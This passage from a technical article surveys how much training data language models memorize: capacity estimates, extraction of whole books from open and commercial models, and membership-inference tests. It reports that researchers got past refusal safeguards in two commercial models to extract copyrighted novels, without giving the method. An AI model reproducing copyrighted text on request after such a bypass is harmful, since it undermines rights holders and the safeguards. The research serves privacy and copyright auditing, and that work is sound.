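Training time explains some of the gap between 2 and 3.6, since the networks that learned random tokens saw each sequence tens of thousands of times. It can't explain all of it, because Basareh and colleagues used nearly as many exposures. But they required perfect accuracy, a much stricter standard than that of Morris and colleagues, who count the bits that a full network can still save on every sequence without getting any of them entirely right. Networks may also need extra mechanisms to recall facts, because they have to find the right answer from a name or a question and not just from the preceding tokens. Nobody has yet trained the same network on both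 kinds of data with the same scoring to measure how much each of these differences matters.

A few bits per parameter is a sensible estimate of capacity for text or facts that a model has seen very often. The amount a model stores about rare material depends much more on its training than on its size, and can be lower by a factor of 20 or more.

### A budget for real models

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can hold 3.6 gigabytes, an average of about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens.

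If the weights held only books, the same 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 74,000 long novels. A long novel has about 130,000 tokens, and encoding it with the help of a good language model takes roughly 3 bits per token, for a total of 390,000 bits, or 49 kilobytes. This rate is somewhat higher than 2.4 bits per token, the limit in Hoffmann's scaling law as the model and its training set grow.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Li. The table repeats the calculation for this model, with a training set as long as Llama 3's to make the two comparable. For each model, the second row uses a lower capacity from the biography experiments, which is 2 bits per parameter for an ordinary network and about 1.5 for a mixture of experts, after the reduction that Allen-Zhu and Li found.

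| Model | Bits per parameter | Capacity | Average per token over 15 trillion tokens | Novels, if the weights held nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 0.0019 bits | 74,000 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2 | 2 GB | 0.0011 bits | 41,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | 3.6 | 720 GB | 0.38 bits | 14.8 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | 1.5 | 300 GB | 0.16 bits | 6.2 million |

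Even the larger model could not hold all of its training text. At 3 bits per token, 720 gigabytes can hold 1.9 trillion tokens, about an eighth of a training set of that length. But with 200 times as many parameters, the larger model could store a noticeable fraction of its text, while the smaller one could store only a negligible fraction. The argument that weights are too small to contain much of their training data is therefore far weaker for today's largest open models than for small ones.

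No real model holds anywhere near this many books, because the same weights also store grammar, general knowledge and everything else the model can do. The amount of training required is another limit. If reaching full capacity takes 1,000 exposures to each novel, as it does for invented biographies, then 74,000 novels would take up 64% of Llama 3's training tokens.

Neither limit matters for a single novel. Even 1,000 copies would make up less than 0.001% of the training tokens, and storing every word would use about 0.0014% of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. Storing the novel would add 0.00000003 bits per token to the average across the training set, which is far too little to detect by measuring that average.

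## Extracting training text from released models

Extraction means getting a model to output a passage of its training data exactly or almost exactly. It works on finished models of any size, and it addresses the third question, whether one particular text is in the weights. A single novel is too small a part of the training data to show up in an average, but a model that has memorized the novel may reproduce it.

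### The standard test

Researchers usually take a 100-token passage from the training data, prompt the model with the first 50 tokens (about 38 words), and check whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. The model outputs its most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. The test follows a definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), and Meta and Google have used it in reports on their own models.

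A yes-or-no answer can overstate or understate how likely a model is to produce a passage. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 51%. Each is the most probable choice, so the passage passes the test. But sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, would produce the whole passage only about twice in a quadrillion attempts. If the model instead gives 49 of the correct tokens a probability of 100% and the other one 45%, while giving 50% to an incorrect token in its place, the passage fails the test even though sampling would produce it in 45% of attempts.

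Jamie Hayes and colleagues therefore introduced a probabilistic form of the test. A passage's extraction probability is the product of the probabilities of its 50 target tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Researchers can compute p without sampling, because a single pass of the model over the passage gives the probability of each token. They usually restrict generation to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so p is zero if any correct token falls outside those 40.

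If the model generates the target with probability p when given the prompt, the target's code length is −log₂ p bits. A 50-token passage that the model reproduces half the time therefore has a code length of 1 bit. At 3 bits per token, the rate assumed earlier for a novel that the model has not memorized, 50 tokens would take 150 bits, and sampling would produce them about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. The weights supply the other 149 bits.

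### Size, duplication and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues ran the greedy test on GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on a public 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. They tested equal numbers of passages that appeared hundreds of times in the Pile and passages that appeared only a few times. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages a model could complete by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the number of times a passage appeared in the training data and with the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

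To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Larger GPT-2 models completed barely more passages than smaller ones.

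These percentages are far higher than the share of the Pile the models could reproduce, because the test passages included so many duplicates. In a plain random sample, the largest model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages from their first 950 tokens, and the largest GPT-2 model completed 2%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable. That is about 8 gigabytes of text, or 1 gigabyte at Shannon's rate of one bit per letter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 2.7 gigabytes, so the result is possible, but the text would fill more than a third of the model's capacity if all of it were distinct. Much of it is probably duplicated. A software licence with a thousand copies in the Pile counts a thousand times towards the 1%, but the model needs to store it only once.

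Larger models reproduced more training text than smaller ones in the same family, but this did not hold between families. Meta's OPT models were trained on data that overlapped with the Pile but had fewer duplicates, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. In another comparison, removing duplicates before training cut extraction by a factor of three for passages that had appeared fewer than 35 times. It did not help with passages that had appeared more than about 100 times, probably because it missed some near-copies.

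### Inserting texts at random

Passages that appear often in real training data also differ from rare ones in other ways. In one family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that passages with about 140 copies were easier to reproduce than those with 160 to 196, because many of the passages with about 140 copies were mostly blank space. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which passages to insert and how often. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, inserting each test passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also trained a matching version of each model without the insertions.

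The results match Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger models memorize more and need fewer copies of a text to do so. But the number of copies isn't enough to predict memorization, because a text's frequency relative to the rest of the data also matters. With the same number of copies, models memorized less when the training set was five times larger. Junk text similarly reduced what networks learned from invented biographies.

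How much text can be extracted also depends on when it appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. Checkpoints saved during training showed that it had learned the texts and then forgotten them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, more text was extractable than when they spread the insertions over the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks get better at memorizing with practice, which could add to this effect, but forgetting alone might explain it.

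Wei and colleagues recommend training on larger datasets and placing sensitive material early in training. These measures reduce the risk for a given document but don't eliminate it, and a larger dataset may include more sensitive documents.

The study also compared passages from popular and little-read books long out of copyright. When the training data contained equal numbers of copies, the smaller model memorized both kinds about equally, and the larger one memorized the popular books only slightly better. This suggests that famous books are easier to extract mainly because training sets contain more copies of them or their passages.

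How often someone could extract a personal detail depended heavily on what they already knew. After an 8-billion-parameter model had seen 16 copies of an invented biography, someone who had the rest of the text could recover a missing detail almost every time, but someone who had only the person's name succeeded much less often. The name alone worked better when the model had seen many paraphrases of a biography than when it had seen the same number of exact copies. Like the biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, these results show that a fact can become easier to retrieve when its wording varies, even though no single wording is then as easy to extract.

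### Whole books in open-weight models

Llama 3.1 70B has an average extraction rate of about 0.6% for random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used in training. But Cooper and colleagues found that the model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

They tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public. They started a new 100-token passage every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and computed the extraction probability of each passage's second half, the target. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which means that the target takes no more than 10 bits to encode. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted target.

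By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The next table gives coverage at stricter limits, with the number of bits needed to encode a 50-token target at each limit. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

| Model | Book | 1% or more (6.6 bits) | 10% or more (3.3 bits) | 50% or more (1 bit) |
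|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels. For most of the 200 books, as for *Sandman Slim*, coverage was below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models did not always reproduce more of a given book. At the strictest limit, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

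Models of similar size also differed greatly. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of a book than older ones of similar size, although Meta had enlarged the training set with each generation, which by itself would be expected to dilute each book and reduce memorization. Extra copies of the books or repeated passes over them could explain the increase, but the measurements cannot distinguish between these causes.

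The 50-token prompt limits how much text can be extracted. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% with that prompt to nearly 80% with an 800-token one. But some passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prompt length tested.

The test supplies 50 tokens of the true text before every target, so high coverage doesn't mean that the whole book could be extracted in one piece. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its first six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, and each new prompt consisted of the text it had just written. They used beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and involves no random choices. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, where they supplied the next chapter heading. The output had a similarity of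 0.992 out of 1 to the 304-page book, and most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capitals. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test rejects a 50-token continuation that differs from the original only by a space next to a dash, though a reader would still call it a copy. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count every continuation within five edits of the target, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. They define the near-verbatim extraction probability as the sum of the probabilities of all these continuations.

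There are too many near-matches to add up their probabilities one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token target in at most two places. Sampling works in principle, but a reliable estimate can take around 100,000 samples for each passage. The new method instead uses beam search, which takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. At each step it extends the 20 most probable partial continuations, and at the end it adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the target. Because the search drops some continuations along the way, the sum is a lower bound on the true total.

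For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of producing a near-copy. Across 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share that counted as extracted depended on the test:

| Test | Passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, exact match | 0.61% |
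| Extraction probability of at least 0.1%, exact match | 1.42% |
| Greedy decoding, up to five edits | 1.62% |
| Extraction probability of at least 0.1%, up to five edits | 2.57% |

The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, so lucky guesses alone do not explain the looser test's results.

The exact test misses more extractable passages in larger models. In *The Great Gatsby*, allowing near-copies added 76 passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's 40 most likely choices. The model might have learned from several editions of the novel that differ in spelling and punctuation.

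### Commercial models

Companies that run their models on their own servers usually show users only the output, so outsiders can't compute extraction probabilities. These models are also trained to hold conversations, not to continue a text, and many have safeguards against reciting copyrighted work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more. They had to bypass safeguards before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would comply with the opening request, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a bypass.

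They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, almost exact stretches and in the right order. A program finds the runs of words that match the book, joins runs separated by only a few words, and then discards every stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. Words in the gaps don't count, and neither does a second copy of the same passage. Chance similarities are therefore very unlikely to add to the score, but the rules also exclude some real copying.

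The best-known result is for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest stretch | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Most experiments recovered far less, with recall of at most 10%. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright and two that are not, mostly choosing titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. They extracted more than 94% of four books, including *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text; the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words.

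Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model, and most figures come from a single run, so the figures don't rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of the text when they started again from the beginning of each chapter. The four companies have since released newer models, and these percentages may not apply to them.

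As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue its opening closely enough for the experiment to proceed. The models also produced a good deal of text that did not count as extraction. For example, when asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and plot but no passage long and exact enough to count, so its recall for that book was zero.

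### Can a model output anything?

Critics of such results often point out, correctly, that with enough effort a user can get a language model to output any text. Extraction is therefore evidence of memorization to the extent that the prompt, luck in sampling and the model's general knowledge cannot account for the output. For example, a 50-token passage that would take 150 bits to encode without memorization can get those bits from any of these three sources or from the model's memory of the passage.

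Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. Random output would eventually contain any passage, so what matters is how many attempts it takes. An extraction probability of 0.1% means about 1,000 attempts on average, so luck supplies only 10 of the 150 bits. Cooper and colleagues also tested a novel that appeared after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, they found one passage out of about 62,000 with a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁶. Luck would have to supply about 53 bits to produce that passage, far more than the 10-bit limit allows.

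Short passages are harder to attribute to memorization because a model can sometimes complete them from general knowledge. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B 50-token prompts from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. The model continued 7.54% of the training passages correctly for 10 tokens, compared with about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were no better than guesses. Over 50 tokens, it correctly continued 0.74% of the training passages and only one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

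To turn this comparison into a test, they rank a candidate passage's extraction probability among those of N comparable unseen passages:

P = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A candidate passage that the model had not seen in training would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Ranked with 5,000 other unseen passages, it would come first about once in 5,001 cases, so a candidate that comes first has a p-value of 0.02%. With the false-positive rate held at about 0.1%, the test detected memorization in 2.64% of the training passages using 50-token targets and 1.06% using 10-token targets. The test is valid only if the comparison passages are truly unseen and similar to the candidate in source and style. The first condition is hard to meet because web text contains many near-copies. Cooper and colleagues argue that some earlier reports of models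 reciting unseen text, including the one by Morris and colleagues, overlooked such copies.

The same comparison can show when a model is copying the answer from its prompt. When given a passage and asked to repeat it, a version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions did so equally often for 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, so its success on the training passages is not evidence that it memorized them. The standard test uses the text that comes before the target as the prompt, so nobody can add hints about the target.

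A researcher who searches for whatever prompt works best can end up supplying the target in disguise. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a limit on this. They search for the shortest prompt, usually a meaningless string of tokens, that makes the model output a given text exactly, and then calculate

adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt found

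One test searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text, and counts the text as memorized if it is longer than the prompt. The search never found a prompt shorter than the text for random strings or for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, it found one for almost half of the famous quotations tested. It also found one for some Wikipedia sentences, typically ones that appear many times on the web.

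But a ratio above 1 does not always show that a model memorized the text. Cooper and colleagues found a short prompt that made Llama 2 13B output a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then did the same with a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. This is probably possible because the ratio counts all tokens equally, although an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 15 bits, far more than a token of predictable English. Even at 5 bits per token, a 12-token sentence takes only 60 bits, and five prompt tokens can carry 75. A stricter test would compare the bits in the prompt with the text's code length under a reference model. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention a threshold of this kind but used the simpler one in their experiments.

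This problem disappears when the output is long enough. The six tokens used to start *Harry Potter* can carry at most 102 bits, and the chapter headings add very little. The novel has about 80,000 words and would take roughly 300,000 bits to encode at 3 bits per token. That rate already accounts for general knowledge of English and fantasy novels, and beam search involves no random sampling, so nearly all of the 300,000 bits must have come from the model's memory of the book.

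### When extraction fails

Failure to extract a text does not prove that it is absent from the weights. The prompt may be too short, as with *Beloved*, or the model may refuse to continue, as GPT-4.1 did. A model can also store much of the information in a passage and still have almost no chance of producing it.

Cooper and colleagues measured how common this last case is by comparing each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author. They first removed the later books' quotations of older texts, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a prequel to *The Hunger Games*. They then used the probability of the most probable remaining passage in each later book as the limit for what the model could predict without memory. These limits ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or about 90 to 70 bits for 50 tokens. They counted passages in the older book with probabilities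 above the limit as memorized.

By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the limit. Because the limit depends on a single later book, the evidence is weak for passages close to it. But when Cooper and colleagues required a probability 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still qualified.

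Much less of that text could be extracted in practice. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was in passages that 100,000 attempts would almost certainly reproduce exactly, or 18.7% if near-copies are counted. A passage with a 10⁻²¹ probability of being generated on each attempt would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that a model has demonstrably memorized and would also reproduce within a realistic number of attempts.

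Wei and colleagues found the same gap with their inserted texts. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the exact-match test detected no memorization until there were 16 copies, but the model's average code length for the passages was measurably lower after four.

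## Detecting training data that cannot be extracted

Suppose that a 50-token passage takes 150 bits to encode under a model that has never trained on it, and 140 bits under one that has. Training has made the passage about 1,000 times more probable, but sampling would still need around 10⁴² attempts to produce it, too many for anyone ever to extract it. Someone who already has a copy can still measure its code length under a model and look for signs of the 10-bit reduction. This is membership inference, or judging from a model whether a given example was in its training data.

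Just knowing that a person's record was in the training set can be sensitive. *Leak It* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on the records of people with one disease, where that knowledge reveals the person's diagnosis.

A model gives only one code length for the tested passage, and an unseen passage in plainer prose might also take 140 bits. The tester therefore has to estimate how many bits the tested passage would take if the model had not been trained on it.

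### The loss-threshold test

The simplest test does not account for this problem. It labels every passage with a loss below a cut-off as a member of the training set. Morris and colleagues applied it to the models they had trained on web text without duplicates. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that were members with the share of members that were flagged. With equal numbers of members and non-members, flagging half the passages at random scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In some cases the test scored 0.97 even though they could not extract any training passages.

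They also fitted a law that predicts the score from the size of the training set, D, and the model's capacity, C, which they had estimated from random data:

F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 σ(−0.034 (D/C − 33.14))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The preprint gives the ratio as C/D, but it must be D/C. Morris and colleagues say that the score falls to 0.5 as the training set grows without limit, which is the result with D/C. With C/D, the score would approach about 1.

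To check the law, they chose training sets that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 and trained models with the design of GPT-2 on them. These are the results for the largest, which has about 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.959 |

The law gives the three predictions when D/C is about 107, 48 and 12. Those values are in the proportion 9 to 4 to 1, as are the sizes of the training sets, which is further evidence that the ratio should be D/C.

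All three training sets are tiny by current standards. The predicted score is within 0.0001 of random guessing's score at 20 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that loss-based tests fail on average for heavily trained models. This is plausible because the capacity estimate implies that Llama 3 can store only about 0.12 bits per 64-token passage, while the code lengths of two unrelated passages can differ by tens of bits.

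The prediction applies to an average passage in a training set without duplicates. Passages that contain rare words or appear many times can take up far more than an average share of the weights.

### Comparing models trained with and without the example

A stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, compares each passage with itself:

1. The tester trains many comparison models, each on a random half of a large pool of examples. About half of these models have then trained on any given passage.
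2. The tester measures the passage's loss under every comparison model and fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on it and another to the rest.
3. The tester measures the loss under the target model and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

For the passage that takes 140 bits with training and 150 without, suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 5 bits. If the target model uses 142 bits, the ratio is about 3.3 to 1 in favour of membership. At 145 bits, the ratio is 1 and the test gives no information.

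Training the comparison models is so expensive that earlier researchers used LiRA only on small models and datasets. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They used 128 for most tests, since adding more hardly helped. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 here too. Each target model went once through 20 training tokens per parameter:

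| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The law of Morris and colleagues predicts a score of almost exactly 0.5 for a loss threshold at this ratio. LiRA's score is a different measure, but its results are clearly above guessing, so the weights of these models carry faint traces of the training data that a threshold would probably miss. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in this setting.

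The AUC shows no clear trend with model size, and details of the training run may matter as much as size. In another experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass through the data, compared with 0.678. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning rate.

Repetition had a clearer effect. After ten passes, the same model reached an AUC of 0.797. With a 44-million-parameter model, two passes through half of the data gave 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass through all of it, although the total amount of training was equal. With the training set fixed at 8.3 million examples, training data was easier to detect in larger models, as the law suggests.

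The law fits less well for small training sets. In the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger sets. The small sets probably gave low AUCs because these models were trained on each example only once, so a small set also meant a short run in which the model learned little.

### Averages and individual documents

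A few people can be seriously exposed even when the AUC is near 0.5. Suppose 1% of the training documents always score higher than every non-member, while the other 99% are indistinguishable from non-members. The AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet a tester with a high cut-off could identify every document in that 1% with no false alarms. Researchers therefore often also report the share of members a test finds at a fixed, very low rate of false alarms.

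*Leak It* found a real case of this kind, using a test that only samples text from a model and has no access to probabilities. Averaged over many documents, sampling separated members from non-members no better than a baseline that used only the documents' text and no model. But a 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce training text word for word for a small group of documents that are not visible in the benchmark average.

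LiRA can be fairly accurate on average and still be unreliable for individual documents. When Hayes and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, many of LiRA's classifications flipped. For many documents, the classification was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, because chance differences between runs affected the loss at least as much as training on the document did.

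Even the highest scores left much doubt about membership. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be members in the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of all candidates were members, so a place in the top 1,000 multiplies the odds of membership by about 2.5. If only one candidate in a hundred had been a member, the same result would raise the chance of membership from 1% to about 2.4%.

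Hayes and colleagues also could not extract any of the 713 passages with a realistic number of attempts. The easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how easily a passage could be extracted and how easily LiRA could detect it. This makes sense because extraction depends on the passage's total probability, including whatever general knowledge contributes, while LiRA responds only to the change made by training on the passage. That change can be easy to detect even if the passage remains extremely improbable.

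Examples from late in training were easier to detect than earlier ones. Similarly, the Hubble models retained inserted texts better when the texts appeared near the end of training.

### Without comparison models

Almost nobody testing a released model can retrain it 128 times, so testers usually compare texts they think were in the training data with texts they think were not, often because the latter are newer. Hayes and colleagues note that such tests have reached AUCs of around 0.8, but a test can succeed by picking up differences in topic and style between the newer and older texts. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) evaluated the main tests on the Pythia models and found that most of the tests did barely better than guessing.

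Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured how much the choice of texts matters. A public index gives the exact number of copies of any sentence in the training data of Pythia and OLMo 2. Nik Khah took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels, plus twelve famous lines such as the openings of novels. Most of the non-members were the same sentences with one word replaced by a near-synonym, after a check that the new version did not occur in the data. The loss test gave these results on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model:

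| Training sentences | Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| From mid-novel, 1 to 9 copies | Mostly one-word edits | 0.66 |
| From mid-novel, 10 to 99 copies | Mostly one-word edits | 0.59 |
| From mid-novel, 100 to 999 copies | Mostly one-word edits | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, typically about 1,200 copies | One-word edits | 0.83 |
| The same famous lines | Modern sentences written for the test | 0.94 |

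Repeating a sentence more often, up to 1,000 copies, did not make it easier to detect. The last two rows use the same members and the same model, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.94 comes entirely from the change in non-members. Neither figure is precise, because there are only twelve famous lines.

A test that compares each sentence with a one-word edit of it would also look more accurate than it is. The model predicted the original sentence better than its edit in more than 90% of pairs, by about 0.4 nats per token. But the gap was about the same whether the original had one copy in the training data or a hundred, so it mostly reflected the author's better choice of word.

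To hold the wording fixed, Nik Khah also ran each sentence through an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size. The two training sets contain very different numbers of copies of many sentences. If exposure leaves a trace, the model trained on more copies of a sentence should predict it relatively better. Within each novel it did, but for models with about 7 billion parameters the correlation was only −0.08, where −1 would be perfect, and exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. For the pair with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.07 and could have been chance.

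The famous lines are common in both training sets, so these data cannot show whether a model predicts such a line easily because it was trained on many copies or because of whatever made the line famous. Nik Khah suggests inserting unique texts during training to separate the two explanations. The Hubble experiment did this and found a trace after only four copies, but a faint trace was easier to find there because the passages were longer, the training set was fairly small, and there was a matching model trained without the insertions.

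Longer texts give a tester more evidence. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) combined the results for many paragraphs into a single test of a document or a whole dataset, and succeeded where tests on short passages had failed. If training shifts each paragraph's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the AUC for one paragraph is about 0.53. Over 1,000 independent paragraphs, the shift adds up to 3.2 standard deviations and the AUC is about 0.99. But a small difference in style between members and non-members adds up in the same way.

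A convincing claim that a model trained on a particular document also needs a known false alarm rate, meaning how often the test would flag the document if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that rate directly would require versions of the model trained without the document, which an outsider does not have. Nik Khah cites an argument by Zhang and colleagues that membership tests cannot prove that a model trained on a document.

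An owner who plans ahead can get around this. Before publishing a page, the owner picks one of a million random strings and adds it to the text. If a model later assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999,999, there is only a one in a million chance that this would have happened without training on the string. A few exposures may leave too little trace, as with the random eight-digit numbers that Tan and colleagues used, so an owner would probably need many copies of the string, or many pages with different strings.

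A positive result of this kind would show that the model trained on the string, but not how much of the surrounding page the weights store. A negative result is even less informative, because most documents in a large training set may leave no detectable trace.

### Working backwards from the weights

All of these tests start from a candidate text, but some researchers have tried to recover the training data from the weights without one. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a large share of the training images of some small networks that sorted images into two classes.

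Their method relies on a theorem about where training ends up. For certain simple kinds of network, long training pushes the weights θ, up to an overall scale, towards a solution of a problem that *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) writes as

minimize ‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ φ(xᵢ, θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here φ is the network's output for the image xᵢ, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class. In words, the weights should be as small as possible while still classifying every training image correctly by a fixed margin. Calculus then gives a condition that the weights have to meet:

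θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇φ(xᵢ, θ)

The gradient ∇φ lists how much the output for an image changes with each weight, and λᵢ is zero unless the image lies on the margin. In a single-layer network the gradient is the image itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of training images. Haim and colleagues search for images and values of λ that satisfy the condition for the given weights. Images off the margin drop out of the sum, so this method cannot recover them.

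*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes. It also showed that training with weight decay makes the method work for networks with standard starting weights, which the original version could not handle.

The method is unlikely to work on a large language model. The condition gives one equation per weight, and even 500 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain about 1.5 million unknown numbers. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights, so it would give 8 billion equations for 15 trillion unknown tokens. Its training also stops long before the weights could satisfy the condition.

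More recent work on language models has a more modest goal. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start from two sets of weights, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. They use gradients, which show how training on a document would move the weights, to pick the documents from a large public collection that best match the change between the two. They then train a model on the selection to see how close it comes to the original:

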